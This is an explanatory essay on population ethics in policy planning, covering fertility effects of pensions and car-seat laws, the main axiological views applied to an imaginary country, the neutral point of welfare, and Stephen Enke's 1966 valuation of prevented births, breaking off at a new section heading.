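# Population ethics in planning: what AI advisers would recommend, and what coercive programmes did

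## Why population questions reach planners and their advisers

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will be born and how many people there will be. Parents make such choices, and so do governments, often without intending to. In 1991 Brazil gave its rural workers the same old-age pension rules as its urban workers. Almost none of the rural workers had held the formal jobs that earlier schemes required. The reform more than tripled the present value of the pensions they could expect, and it led them to have fewer children.

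Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, measured the change by comparing rural women, whose pension prospects had risen sharply, with urban women, whose prospects had barely changed. Soon after the reform, a rural woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.9 percentage points lower, a fall of 8 per cent. All of this early drop was among women aged 30 to 44. Over the first 20 years, completed family size fell by 1.3 children on average. Danzer and Zyska explain the result with an old idea in economics, that people with few ways to save rely on their children for support in old age, so a state pension makes another child less necessary.

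Economists disagree about how general this is. *What Explains Fertility?*, a working paper on the Italian reforms of the 1990s, found that workers who faced less generous pensions went on to have more children. But *Bismarck in the bedroom?*, which follows national birth rates around 23 pension reforms in data going back to 1870, found no average effect of the kind most models predict. National averages can hide a strong response in one group. Still, rural Brazilians had unusually little else to fall back on in old age, so the Brazilian figure is probably a poor guide to what a pension reform would do in, say, Denmark.

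Suppose an official has to judge whether the Brazilian reform was worth its cost. The official can add up the gains to elderly people and the burden on taxpayers, but must also decide how to treat the children whom rural women would otherwise have had. The official might count their absence as a loss, count it as a relief to crowded schools and farmland, or leave them out. The philosopher John Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, points out that leaving them out amounts to valuing their lives at zero, which is itself a position on population. He finds the same practice throughout cost-benefit analysis. Governments put a value on the lives that safer roads save, but none on the children whom the people saved go on to have. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, traces the habit to what he calls the intuition of neutrality, the common feeling that an extra person's existence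 is in itself neither good nor bad. He shares this intuition but argues that we should reject it.

American car-seat laws show how much an assessment of a policy can depend on giving no weight to births that never happen. The laws require young children to ride in safety seats, and a third seat is hard to fit in the back of an ordinary car. Nickerson and Solomon (2024), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, estimate that the laws prevented 57 child deaths and about 8,000 births in 2017. The effect on births appears only for third children, in households with a car and a man present, where adults probably occupy both front seats. This pattern makes the car seat a believable cause. Republicans on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee had already used these estimates in *Cars Kids and Unintended Costs* (2020), where they compared the two totals and observed that the unintended effect touched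 more lives than the intended one. Weighing a birth that never happened against the death of a child involves a strong moral claim, and so does giving that birth no weight.

### What goes into a social welfare function and what comes out

Economists have a standard tool for comparing policies by their effects on people, the social welfare function, which is a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one score for an outcome. The legal scholar Matthew Adler sets out the steps in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*. The analyst describes each possible outcome as a list of what every person would have over a lifetime, such as income, health, leisure and years of life. A measure of welfare converts each person's entry into a number, on a scale that allows comparison between people. The function then ranks that list of numbers against the lists for other outcomes. Since no government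 knows exactly what a policy will bring, the analyst treats the policy as a set of outcomes with probabilities, and needs one more rule to turn the ranking of outcomes into a ranking of policies.

Imagined welfare levels for two people show how the choice of function can change which policy ranks higher. Under one policy their welfare would be 10 and 2, and under the other 6 and 5. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so the first policy ranks higher, 12 to 11. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. It transforms each number with a curve that flattens as it rises, then adds the results. If the curve is a square root, the scores are about 4.58 and 4.69, and the second policy ranks higher. Adler says outright that the choice of function is an ethical one.

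His basic set-up assumes that every person on the list exists in every outcome. The Brazilian reform breaks that assumption because more people exist without it. When two outcomes have the same number of people, total and average welfare always rank them the same way, since averaging divides both totals by the same number. When the numbers of people differ, the rankings can differ too. For example, three people with welfare of 6, 3 and 5 have a higher total than two people with 7 and 5 (14 against 12), but a lower average (a little under 5 against 6).

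A view about how to compare outcomes for a fixed group does not settle how to compare groups of different sizes. Hilary Greaves stresses this gap at the start of *Population axiology*, her survey of the field. Filling it requires a population axiology, which is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists or how many people exist.

### Same people, same number, different number

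The usual way of sorting these choices comes from Derek Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), part of his book *Reasons and Persons*. Same People Choices affect neither who will live in the future nor how many people will. Same Number Choices affect who will live but not how many. Different Number Choices affect both.

Parfit's last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), illustrates the differences with three imaginary women. Ruth is pregnant, and a painless treatment would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. The same child will exist whatever she does, so refusing the treatment would be worse for that child. Clare has not yet conceived. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have a child who will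 die at forty or no child at all. Parfit thinks most people would say that Clare ought to wait and that Sarah may have the child.

Brazil's pension reform is a Different Number Choice, like Sarah's. Many policies change the number of births in ways that nobody can foresee, and Parfit thinks it is reasonable to ignore those effects. That reasoning doesn't apply where economists have measured how a policy affects births.

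Clare's case is an example of what Parfit named the non-identity problem. If she does not wait, her child cannot complain that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed if she had waited, and forty good years are no worse for him than no life. A child conceived a month earlier or later grows from a different pair of cells and is a different person. Anything that changes when couples meet or conceive therefore changes who is born, and the changes spread. Few people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

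Parfit applied the problem to a whole society, imagining a community that must decide whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it chooses Depletion, life will be slightly better for two centuries than under Conservation, and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. By the time the bad effects arrive, the policy has changed so many marriages and conceptions that nobody then alive would have existed under Conservation. Depletion has therefore made none of them worse off, and it was better for the people who chose it. If an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone, there is no objection to Depletion.

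Parfit took this as a reason to give up the premise. He proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This principle explains why Clare should wait, but it does not apply when the numbers differ. For those cases he hoped for a wider theory, which he called Theory X.

Parfit also asked whether rights could explain the objection to having a child who will have a poor start in life, and thought they could not fully explain it. After a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argued that someone in that position can waive any right he had to a better start.

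Philosophers still disagree about whether a loss matters less when it leaves no particular person worse off. Parfit imagined two medical programmes, only one of which could be funded. In one, doctors treat pregnant women and spare 1,000 children a year a handicap. In the other, doctors advise women to postpone conception, and each year 1,000 healthy children are born in place of 1,000 different children with the handicap. He judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and called this the No-Difference View. By 2017 he acknowledged that it had not won the agreement he once expected. Many people think we have a reason to avoid making future lives worse, but a weaker one when nobody in particular ends up worse off. A planner who agrees with them will spend less on preventing climate damage two centuries from now than one who accepts Parfit's view, since almost all the people who suffer the damage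 will owe their existence to the policies that caused it.

### Better outcomes and permitted means

The philosopher David Boonin, whose book on the problem Parfit discusses at length, offers one reply to Parfit. Boonin accepts that a woman in Clare's position makes things go much worse by not waiting, but he denies that she acts wrongly, since she makes things worse for no one. As Boonin concedes, this reply is hard to believe when applied to an energy policy whose buried waste will kill tens of thousands of people in 500 years. The position is still coherent, because judging an outcome worse is different from judging an act wrong.

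Broome limits his own work to the value of outcomes, and notes that draconian population policies may be wrong even if they are beneficial, because of what they do to people's freedom. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. It rules out certain means, such as forced sterilisation, however good the outcome. In principle, a pension reform and a sterilisation quota could prevent the same number of births. Under a social welfare function, the coercion would count against the quota only as far as it lowered somebody's welfare, and a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh that loss.

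Greaves observes that even moral theories with side constraints need some account of which outcomes are better. A government that rules out force must still decide how generous to make its pensions and whether to pay for contraception, and to do that it has to compare the outcomes.

### Planners and advisers

A planner here is a person, office or program that picks the policy scoring highest on a stated objective. An adviser informs or recommends while someone else decides. Adler leaves the choice of a social welfare function to whichever officials or institutions the law empowers to make it, such as an elected president or a legislature. An adviser normally has no such power, and its advice changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) starts from this point in an experiment on how 400 South Korean employees invest their workplace pensions.

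People act on advice and sometimes rely on it heavily. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw numerical advice, and then forecast again. When the advice came from two AI systems at once, participants gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. At that rate, an official who expected a housing scheme to bring 300 extra births would end up near 500 after seeing two systems predict 600. The study was small and tested forecasts, which have right answers, and people may well hold their moral views more firmly. However, much of the advice that governments receive about population consists of forecasts.

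An adviser can also settle a decision by choosing what to report. A legislator whose briefing on car-seat laws lists 57 children saved will probably vote for them. If the briefing also lists 8,000 births prevented, the same legislator may hesitate, or may think the extra line absurd. Both briefings are accurate and the legislator still casts the vote, but whoever wrote the briefing has already decided whether prevented births belong in it.

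### The main positions

Philosophers had written about population before *Reasons and Persons*. In 1973 Jan Narveson described common opinion as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", a line that nearly every later survey repeats. Parfit set out the non-identity problem in *Future generations* (1982), two years before the book. But Broome traces the literature on the value of population to Part IV of the book, which leaves its search for Theory X unfinished. No candidate for Theory X has won general acceptance since, and later proofs show that none can satisfy every condition people find compelling.

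Most of the argument concerns four positions. On the total view, an outcome is better when the sum of welfare is greater. On the average view, it is better when welfare per person is greater. On the critical-level view, an added life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds a set level above zero. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The simplest version, the existing-people view, counts only the welfare of those alive when the choice is made.

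## One imaginary country under four welfare formulas

The government of an imaginary country of ten million people has to choose among four plans. The plans differ in how well the present inhabitants will live, how many people will be born, and how well those people will live. A single number represents each person's welfare over their whole life. A life at 10 is excellent, and a life below 0 is bad for the person who lives it. Every plan uses only permissible means, and the forecasts are certain.

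The table shows each plan's score under the four positions. The critical-level score is the total after subtracting the critical level, here 2.5, from each person's welfare. The existing-people score is the total welfare of the present ten million alone.

| Plan | Present ten million | Newcomers | Total (millions) | Average | Critical level 2.5 (millions) | Existing people (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
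| A | 8 | 5 million at 9 | 125 | 8.33 | 87.5 | 80 |
| B | 8.5 | 10 million at 8 | 165 | 8.25 | 115 | 85 |
| C | 5 | 60 million at 3 | 230 | 3.29 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 9 | 2 million at 3 | 96 | 8.0 | 66 | 90 |

Plan B's critical-level score, for example, is 115: 60 from ten million people who are 6 points above the level, and 55 from ten million who are 5.5 points above it. Plan C ranks first on the total view, Plan A on the average view, Plan B on the critical-level view and Plan D on the existing-people view. Plan C ranks last on the other three views. Plan B ranks first or second on all four, which matters to anyone looking for a compromise.

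### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

Plan C leaves the present inhabitants worse off, with 5 each instead of the 8.5 they could have under Plan B. On the total view the newcomers more than make up for this, since sixty million lives at 3 add 180 million and ten million lives at 8 add only 80 million. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, give the basic argument that a happy life is a good thing and, other things being equal, it is better to have more of a good thing. On this view it makes no difference whether the extra welfare goes to someone who already exists, so creating a person at 10 is slightly better than raising a living person from 1 to 10.

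A totalist need not favour population growth in practice. If crowding under Plan C cut the newcomers' welfare from 3 to 1.9, the plan's total welfare would drop to 164 million, below Plan B's.

The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, there is a larger one that the total view ranks higher, even though nobody's life in it is more than barely worth living. Ten million people at 9 have a total of 90 million. A population of 901 million at 0.1 has a slightly higher total, so it counts as better. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's picture of what such lives might be like: work on an assembly line, meals of potatoes, and Muzak. In a "very repugnant" version, the original ten million are at −9 instead of 9, and another 1.801 billion people are at 0.1. The total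 is again just above 90 million, so this population also counts as better than ten million people at 9.

Defenders of the total view often reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable because people have a poor feel for very large numbers. People may also hear "barely worth living" as describing a bad life, although it is good by definition, or picture themselves losing a comfortable life. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) weakens the point about large numbers with an example that compares ten people at 10 with 101 people at 1, where 1 stands for barely surviving in poverty. The total view favours the 101. Most readers can picture a group of that size, and many will still object.

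A better reply is that the conclusion is hard to escape even for someone who has never accepted the total view. If ten million people at 9 are joined by ten million others at 4, and nobody already there is affected, it is hard to see how this makes things worse, since the newcomers have lives worth living. If everyone's welfare then changes to 7, total and average welfare both rise and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement. If any two outcomes can be ranked, then twenty million people at 7 are better than ten million at 9. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. This is a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

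Arrhenius finds the arguments for accepting the repugnant conclusion unsatisfactory. Sakamoto cites Stéphane Zuber and colleagues, who argued in a 2021 paper that avoiding the conclusion should not be the main aim of population ethics. Greaves points out that accepting it has one large advantage, which is that it is consistent with all the other conditions in the known proofs that the appealing conditions conflict.

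### Where zero lies

Even a convinced totalist should hesitate before recommending Plan C, because its lead depends on where the zero level of welfare lies. Suppose the government's statisticians took their figures from a survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and assumed that the bottom of the scale is the zero level. If the true zero level is *z* points higher, everyone's welfare is *z* points lower than the statisticians thought. The total then becomes 165 − 20*z* (in millions) for Plan B, which has twenty million people, and 230 − 70*z* for Plan C, which has seventy million. Plan B therefore ranks first on the total view when *z* is between 1.3 and 8. The other two rankings that don't use a critical level stay the same, because every plan's average falls by *z* and every plan has the same ten million existing people.

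Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight survey estimates of the zero level, which they call the neutral point. The estimates run from 0.56 to 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the country's figures came from the same scale, Plan C would rank first under two of the estimates (0.56 and 1.26) and Plan B under the other six. At the two highest estimates, everyone in Plan C, including the present inhabitants, would have a life that is bad for them.

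Most of the samples were small, but larger ones would not remove the disagreement, because the questions differed. The figure of 0.56 comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said at what point on the ladder life is worse than dying. In a British pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, respondents on average put the level of life satisfaction at which life stops being worth living at 1.26, but the balance point between being satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30.

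Choosing the right question requires a view about what welfare is. If welfare consists of happiness, the zero level is the point at which a person is neither happy nor unhappy, which is plausibly the middle of a happiness scale. If it consists of a person's own judgement of their life, then perhaps people can decide for themselves where zero lies. Dupret and Plant find problems with setting the zero level of a life satisfaction scale at either 5 or 0. Setting it at 5 implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the many people worldwide who rate their lives lower. Setting it at 0 implies that no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony, since nobody can report a score below 0. A number in between avoids both results, but there is no theoretical reason to choose one such number over another.

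Philosophers can define zero without a survey. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets it at the welfare of someone who spends a whole life in a coma and never has an experience. Arrhenius uses a life with no good or bad components. A statistician still can't tell from these definitions which survey answer corresponds to zero. People who accept the same definition can also disagree about particular lives. As Arrhenius notes, someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would call a life of a few happy days worth living, while someone who thinks a good life needs other things might not. Some philosophers also believe that being alive is good in itself, which would put even an empty life above zero. *The Neutrality of Life* objects that this implies either that a very short life of nothing but suffering is worth living, or that a very long life without any pleasure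 or knowledge is better than a good human life.

Data could show what people believe about the zero level and how firmly they believe it, but not whether they are right. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts show how their results change with different neutral points. In the imaginary country, analysts would tell the government that the case for Plan C fails if zero is more than 1.3 points higher than assumed.

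### The average view and whose average counts

Economists often adopt the average view, though few have defended it explicitly. Broome suspects that they want people to be well off and do not particularly care about having many of them. If so, the formula does not quite match that aim, because an average rises when better-off newcomers arrive as well as when existing people do better. Plan A has the highest average because of its five million newcomers at 9, although every present inhabitant would be better off under Plan B or Plan D.

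The main objection to the average view is what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. In a country of ten million people, each with a welfare of 10, adding one million people at −10 lowers the average to about 8.2, while adding ten million people at +1 lowers it to 5.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to create a million miserable lives than ten million lives worth living.

The name may be unfair. Chappell and colleagues reject the average view, but note that a formula can have this implication without treating misery as good. In the example, adding nobody keeps the average at 10, which is better than either addition, so an averagist can say that adding the miserable lives is only the smaller of two losses. That reply fails in a world that is already wretched. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants will make people's children suffer slightly less than the people already there.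 If ten million people live at −10 and another ten million are born at −9, the average rises to −9.5, so on the average view the births are an improvement, which few people can accept.

The result also depends on whom the average covers. The table covers one country, but an averagist who cares about everyone has no obvious reason to stop at its borders. Suppose eight billion people live elsewhere, unaffected by the choice, with average welfare of 5. Plan B then gives the highest world average, because its people exceed 5 by the largest combined amount. If the people elsewhere average 1, Plan C gives the highest. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove the general result: as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to rank outcomes as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at that population's average. They argue that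 the population to include may be far larger than present humanity, since it could include other animals and people who have already died. Averagists who still want to rank Plan A first therefore need a reason to count only this country.

One compromise between the total and average formulas, from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because beyond a certain point extra people add almost nothing to the score. But Arrhenius showed that it leads to the sadistic conclusion. In one version of the formula, if the population starts as a single person at 100, adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

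Sakamoto constructs a formula that avoids both conclusions. It adds a capped function of total welfare to a kind of geometric mean, which falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. But adding one life at exactly zero welfare can greatly lower the score of a flourishing world, even though that life is not bad for the person who lives it.

### Critical levels and critical ranges

A critical level affects Plan C most. Its sixty million newcomers are only half a point above the level of 2.5, so they add 30 million to the total instead of 180 million.

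Broome gives a general argument that some such level must exist. Adding a person to a population makes things worse if her life is terrible and better if it is wonderful enough. If any two outcomes can be ranked, there must be some level in between at which adding her makes things neither better nor worse. There can be only one such level, since a higher one would be better for her and no worse for anyone else. The average view also has such a level, which moves with the average wellbeing of the people already there. In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed that the level should stay constant.

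A critical level of 2.5 has exactly the same effect on the arithmetic as raising the zero level by 2.5 points, but the two imply different things about a person at 1. If zero lies at 2.5, that person has a bad life, so adding it makes the outcome worse. On the critical-level view, the life is good for the person who lives it and harms nobody, yet adding it still makes the outcome worse. Defenders accept this implication to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

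Setting a critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion only in its original form. A population of 1.2 billion at welfare level 2.6, a tenth of a point above the critical level, scores 120 million and beats Plan B. Greaves calls this the weak repugnant conclusion. The conclusion is easier to accept if lives at 2.6 are fairly good, which is a reason to choose a high critical level.

A high critical level, however, makes the sadistic conclusion worse. With the level at 2.5, adding a million people at −10 to the country lowers the total by 12.5 million, while adding ten million at +1 lowers it by 15 million, so adding the miserable lives again ranks as better. This is milder than what the average view implies in that only lives below 2.5 count as a loss, whereas in a country at 10 an averagist counts even a life at 9 as one. But it is harsher in another respect. Arrhenius shows that for any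 population made up entirely of people with bad lives, a critical-level view ranks some population made up entirely of people with lives worth living even lower. Raising the level strengthens this objection, and lowering it brings back the repugnant conclusion.

One response is to replace the critical level with a critical range. One outcome then counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the range. If the higher-scoring outcome changes with the level, the two are unranked. With a range from 0 to 2.5, Plan B beats Plan A and Plan A beats Plan D. Plan C is unranked against all three, because it scores higher than each of them at low critical levels and lower at high ones. This partial ordering, as philosophers call it, would let an adviser rule out A and D and leave the government to choose between B and C.

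Chappell and colleagues think a critical-range theory is less vulnerable to severe objections than the other views they survey, since it can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. But many people want to say that a world of excellent lives is definitely better than a vast population with lives barely worth living, and the theory can't support that claim. Broome raises a different problem for a range that runs upwards from zero without limit. If two people join the population together, one at welfare level 3 and one at −1, adding the first is neutral and adding the second is bad, so adding both should be bad. Yet the theory doesn't rank adding both against adding neither. Thornley objects that on critical-range theories, even lives with no good or bad components can cancel out real goods elsewhere.

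### Views that count only some people

The existing-people view ranks Plan D first because no other plan does as much for the ten million people alive now. Narveson made two arguments for this view in 1967, and Broome restates them. The first is that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never existing, since if she had never existed she would have had no level of welfare. The second is that any duty to promote welfare is owed to the people whose welfare it is, and nobody can owe a person the duty to create her, because if a government did not create her, there would be no one it had failed.

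The simple version counts only present people, so it ignores how good or bad the newcomers' lives are. Plan D's two million newcomers have lives at 3, but if they had lives at −10, the plan would still score 90 million and come first. Greaves gives a starker example in which everyone affected is yet to be born. One future is blissful and the other hellish, and a view that counts only present people ranks them as equally good.

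Other person-affecting views change who counts. One version counts only the people who will exist whichever plan the government chooses. If each plan leads to the birth of different people, as the non-identity problem suggests, only the present ten million count, and Plan D wins again. If two million of the newcomers would be born under every plan, their welfare counts too, and Plan B wins with 101 million, ahead of A with 98, D with 96 and C with 56. But if the government also has a fifth plan, under which nobody is born and the present inhabitants have 7, no newcomer is certain to exist and Plan D returns to first place. This happens even though Plans B and D haven't changed and nobody wants the fifth plan. Greaves regards this dependence on the other available options as a serious defect, though some philosophers defend it.

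Under a harm-only version, a person's shortfall is the gap between her welfare under a plan and the most she could have had under any plan. The best plan has the smallest combined shortfall among the people who exist under it. If all the newcomers differ from plan to plan, Plan D has no shortfall, because its two million newcomers have a welfare of only 3 but could not have had more. If two million newcomers are the same people under every plan, however, those in Plan D could have had 9 under Plan A, so their combined shortfall is 12 million. Plan B is then best, with a combined shortfall of 7 million. The harm-only view therefore works well when the same people exist under every plan, but it ignores large differences in welfare when they don't. It can also count against creating someone with an excellent life if that same person could have had a better one.

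A seemingly more generous formula counts all actual people, meaning everyone who lives at some time. If each plan creates different newcomers, this has the strange result that whichever plan the government carries out turns out to be the best, because only that plan's newcomers count. Choosing Plan C would make Plan C the best because its sixty million newcomers would count, and the same would be true of Plan D and its two million.

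Many people attracted to these views still want to count some newcomers. They think it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan named the Asymmetry. Narveson defended it by arguing that a miserable child has a complaint against those who created her, whereas a child who is never created has none, even if she would have been happy. Timothy Sprigge answered that a happy child who does exist has reason to be grateful, and it is unclear why complaints should count if gratitude does not.

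Taken strictly, the Asymmetry also perversely implies that an empty world can be better than a mostly happy one. Chappell and colleagues imagine a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few suffer from a rare disease that makes life not worth living. An empty world would be better than this one, because the few bad lives count against it while the happy lives count for nothing.

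The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a moderate version, which gives full weight to the welfare of existing people and a fraction of that weight to the welfare of newcomers. His procedure reduces to this weighted sum when each plan creates different people. In the imaginary country, Plan D ranks first only if newcomers count for less than about 7 per cent of an existing person. Above that, Plan B ranks first until the weight reaches 35 per cent, when Plan C overtakes it. Broome likes the theory but doubts its justification. Dasgupta compares possible people to outsiders, who have a weaker claim on a community than its own members have, but a person who may never exist has no claim at all to being created.

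### Can adding people be neutral?

Most person-affecting views rest on the intuition of neutrality, which Broome illustrates with a couple who could have a child. The child would have a good life, and nobody else would gain or lose much. Few of us think the couple do wrong if they decide against it. The intuition covers a range of lives, since people do not first ask whether the child's welfare would be 5 or 7. The range has a lower limit, because almost everyone thinks it bad to create a life of suffering.

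The intuition that adding a person is neutral survives only if an outcome with an extra person can be neither better nor worse than the outcome without her, nor equally good. This is the same idea as a critical range. If adding her at 5 and adding her at 7 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. But the life at 7 is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

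Broome argues that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", because a supposedly neutral addition of people can cancel out a loss to others. According to the intuition, adding ten million people at 4 to ten million at 8 does not make things worse. Having everyone at 7 instead would be better than that, since total welfare would be higher and more equally spread, so it cannot be worse than the original outcome. Compared with the original, however, ten million people have each lost a point, and the only other change is an addition that is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad.

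If every added life between 0 and 10 is neutral in this sense, none of the four plans is better than any other, and the intuition gives a planner no way to choose. This is true even of Plans A and B, although every present inhabitant has more under Plan B. Broome finds the same problem in real policies. Taxes affect how many people are born, and he expects such effects to continue through later generations. If changes in population are neutral and greedy, they could cancel almost any good or harm that a tax does, and working out its costs and benefits would be pointless. Broome considers this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level. As Bykvist (2007) explains, Broome puts that level above the welfare of a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, so he faces a weaker version of the repugnant conclusion.

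Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers Broome's objections to the intuition and maintains that it can be defended if correctly interpreted. Broome himself suggests that part of it may survive as a claim about responsibility. Perhaps the couple would do nothing wrong by refusing to have a child, even though having one would make the world better. He thinks governments might likewise be entitled to ignore the value of a change in population. On that view, a government could accept that Plan C is the best outcome and still choose Plan D without doing wrong.

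## A price for preventing a birth, 1966

The government of the imaginary country knew everyone's lifetime welfare, but real governments have figures for income and consumption instead. The American economist Stephen Enke used such figures to estimate what a poor country gains when one fewer child is born. In *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth*, Enke (1966) put the gain at about $260 in a country where annual income was $100 a head. He also calculated that money spent on birth control could raise income per head a hundred times as much as money invested in industry.

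### What a child costs everyone else

Enke took the viewpoint of a government that wants more output for "those alive today", and asked what a typical infant costs them. Until age 15, the child consumes but produces almost nothing. From 15 to 55, the person produces more than he or she consumes, and the surplus goes to others. The net cost is the early consumption minus the later surplus.

Both amounts are in the future, so Enke converts them into present values at a discount rate of 15 per cent. He divides an amount due in *t* years by 1.15 to the power *t*, because a dollar invested today at that rate would grow by the same factor. A dollar due in 15 years is therefore worth 12 cents today, and one due in 40 years less than half a cent. The child's consumption has a present value of $280. The later surplus totals $840 before discounting, but if it arrives evenly, at $21 a year, it is worth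 only $17 at the time of the birth. The difference is $263, or about 2.6 years' income.

Enke also gives the value of the consumption at other discount rates, $384 at 10 per cent and $212 at 20 per cent. These figures imply that a child consumes $50 to $60 a year on average, or $750 to $900 by age 15. Without discounting, the $840 surplus would roughly cancel that cost, and preventing the birth would bring other people almost no gain. Enke remarks that few heads of government look more than 15 years ahead.

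The economist Ian Livingstone examined the method when Kenya was about to spend heavily on family planning. In *What Do Economists Really Know About Population?* (1975), he doubts that poor countries have an unlimited supply of projects that return 15 per cent. He suggests that once a country has used up the good ones, the next might return 3 per cent. At that rate, Enke's figures make the surplus worth about $310 and the consumption about $650. The child is still a net cost to others, but the surplus from the working years now offsets nearly half of the consumption.

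This sum leaves out the child's own welfare. It counts the food the child eats as a cost, because somebody else could have eaten it, but does not count the good it does the child as a benefit. Livingstone says this amounts to treating all future people as slaves. He also cites the economist Harvey Leibenstein, who likened the sum to a farmer's when deciding how many cows to keep. If the child's consumption counted in the same way as everyone else's, the $280 would be a transfer from other people to the child, with no loss overall. Whether the birth made things better would then depend on whether the child's life was above the zero level.

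### Birth control compared with factories

Enke's hundredfold ratio comes from a separate calculation. He imagines a country of 5 million people, with an annual output of $500 million, that spends $500,000 a year for ten years. If the $5 million goes into industrial plants that return 15 per cent, it adds $750,000 to annual output, an increase of 0.15 per cent. If it goes into contraception at $1 per participant per year, it pays for 500,000 participants each year. They would otherwise have had an average of 0.15 births each per year, so the programme prevents 750,000 births in ten years, or 15 per cent of the starting population. Because income per head is output divided by population, Enke compares the two percentages, and 15 per cent is a hundred times 0.15 per cent.

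With other plausible fertility rates and returns on investment, the ratio ranges from 50 to 250. All these estimates rely on the assumption that a smaller population would produce just as much as a larger one, which is reasonable for ten years because the people whose births were prevented would still have been children.

The example also assumes half a million volunteers, a tenth of the population. By Enke's own estimate, that is about everyone who would be eligible in a typical poor country in the course of a year. He acknowledged that the share of people practising effective birth control was often less than a tenth of the share he had in mind. The ratio therefore describes what a dollar achieves once somebody wants the service. Enke thought birth control could never usefully absorb more than about a twenty-fifth of what governments spent on investments such as dams and cement works, and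 he did not propose to close those down. He put the cost of a full national programme at 10 cents per inhabitant a year.

### Two objectives

The $263 measures output available to people already alive, while the hundredfold ratio measures income per head among everyone alive at the end of the period, including children born in the meantime. A young child lowers both measures, because the child leaves less for others and adds a head without adding output.

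The effect on other people and the effect on income per head can conflict once the child grows up. If 100 people each produce $100 a year, an extra person who produces $80 and consumes $60 leaves $20 for the others but lowers income per head to $99.80. One who produces $120 and consumes $130 costs the others $10 but raises income per head to $100.20. A government that judges births by their effect on other people would welcome the first person and not the second, and a government that judges them by income per head would do the reverse.

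These standards resemble the existing-people view and the average view, but they count output instead of welfare. The difference matters most for parents. Someone who cares only about people alive today should still care that many of them want children, but Enke's calculation gives this no weight. Livingstone points out that it therefore puts the same value on preventing a couple's first child as on preventing their seventh. He reports that Enke later agreed the calculation should have included the value of children to their parents.

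Anne Krueger and Larry Sjaastad had criticised an earlier version of the argument in 1962. They observed that if income per head is the social welfare function, every birth in any population is a mistake, even when the parents bear all the costs. Lam (2012), in *Perspective Paper on "Population Growth" for Copenhagen Consensus 2012*, endorses their point and adds that families don't behave as if they had this objective. Another baby almost always lowers a household's income per head for years, yet most couples who have one wanted it.

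### Bonuses and consent

Enke used his estimates to calculate how much a government could afford to pay people for having fewer children. A vasectomy prevents all the later births a man's wife would have had, so Enke valued it at $275 if she was 25, $193 if she was 30 and $148 if she was 35. He suggested that bonuses might range from $148 to $260, and compared them to a payment of nearly $10,000 in the United States.

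He also proposed paying women for not being pregnant. A fertile woman in her twenties has about a one in four chance of giving birth in a given year, so postponing a birth for a year is worth a quarter of $260, or $65. Only three-fifths of pregnancies end in a live birth, so avoiding a pregnancy for a year is worth $39. The government could therefore pay a woman about $30 a year, in instalments of $10, if a clinic examined her every 17 weeks and found that she was not pregnant. How she avoided pregnancy was "her own affair". The annual payment equalled four months' consumption for an average person.

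Enke regarded bonuses as cheaper than public education because they only move money from taxpayers to participants and use no labour or materials. But part of a bonus may compensate participants for a real loss. A couple who stop having children as soon as somebody explains how presumably did not much want another, but a couple who stop only for $260 may have valued another child at nearly that much. Subtracting their loss almost eliminates society's gain of $263. Livingstone therefore thinks that Enke's figures might be justified for programmes that only inform people and mainly prevent unwanted births. He also objects that the bonuses are family allowances in reverse, because they leave larger families relatively poorer, including children who had no say in the family's size.

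Enke required participation to be voluntary. In free societies, he wrote, the state can slow population growth only to the extent that adults want fewer children. This requirement is a side constraint that his objective does not support, since a birth prevented by force would also be worth $263. He did not discuss whether a man who earns $100 a year can freely refuse $260, a question that India's sterilisation payments later made pressing.

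### How the figures reached Washington

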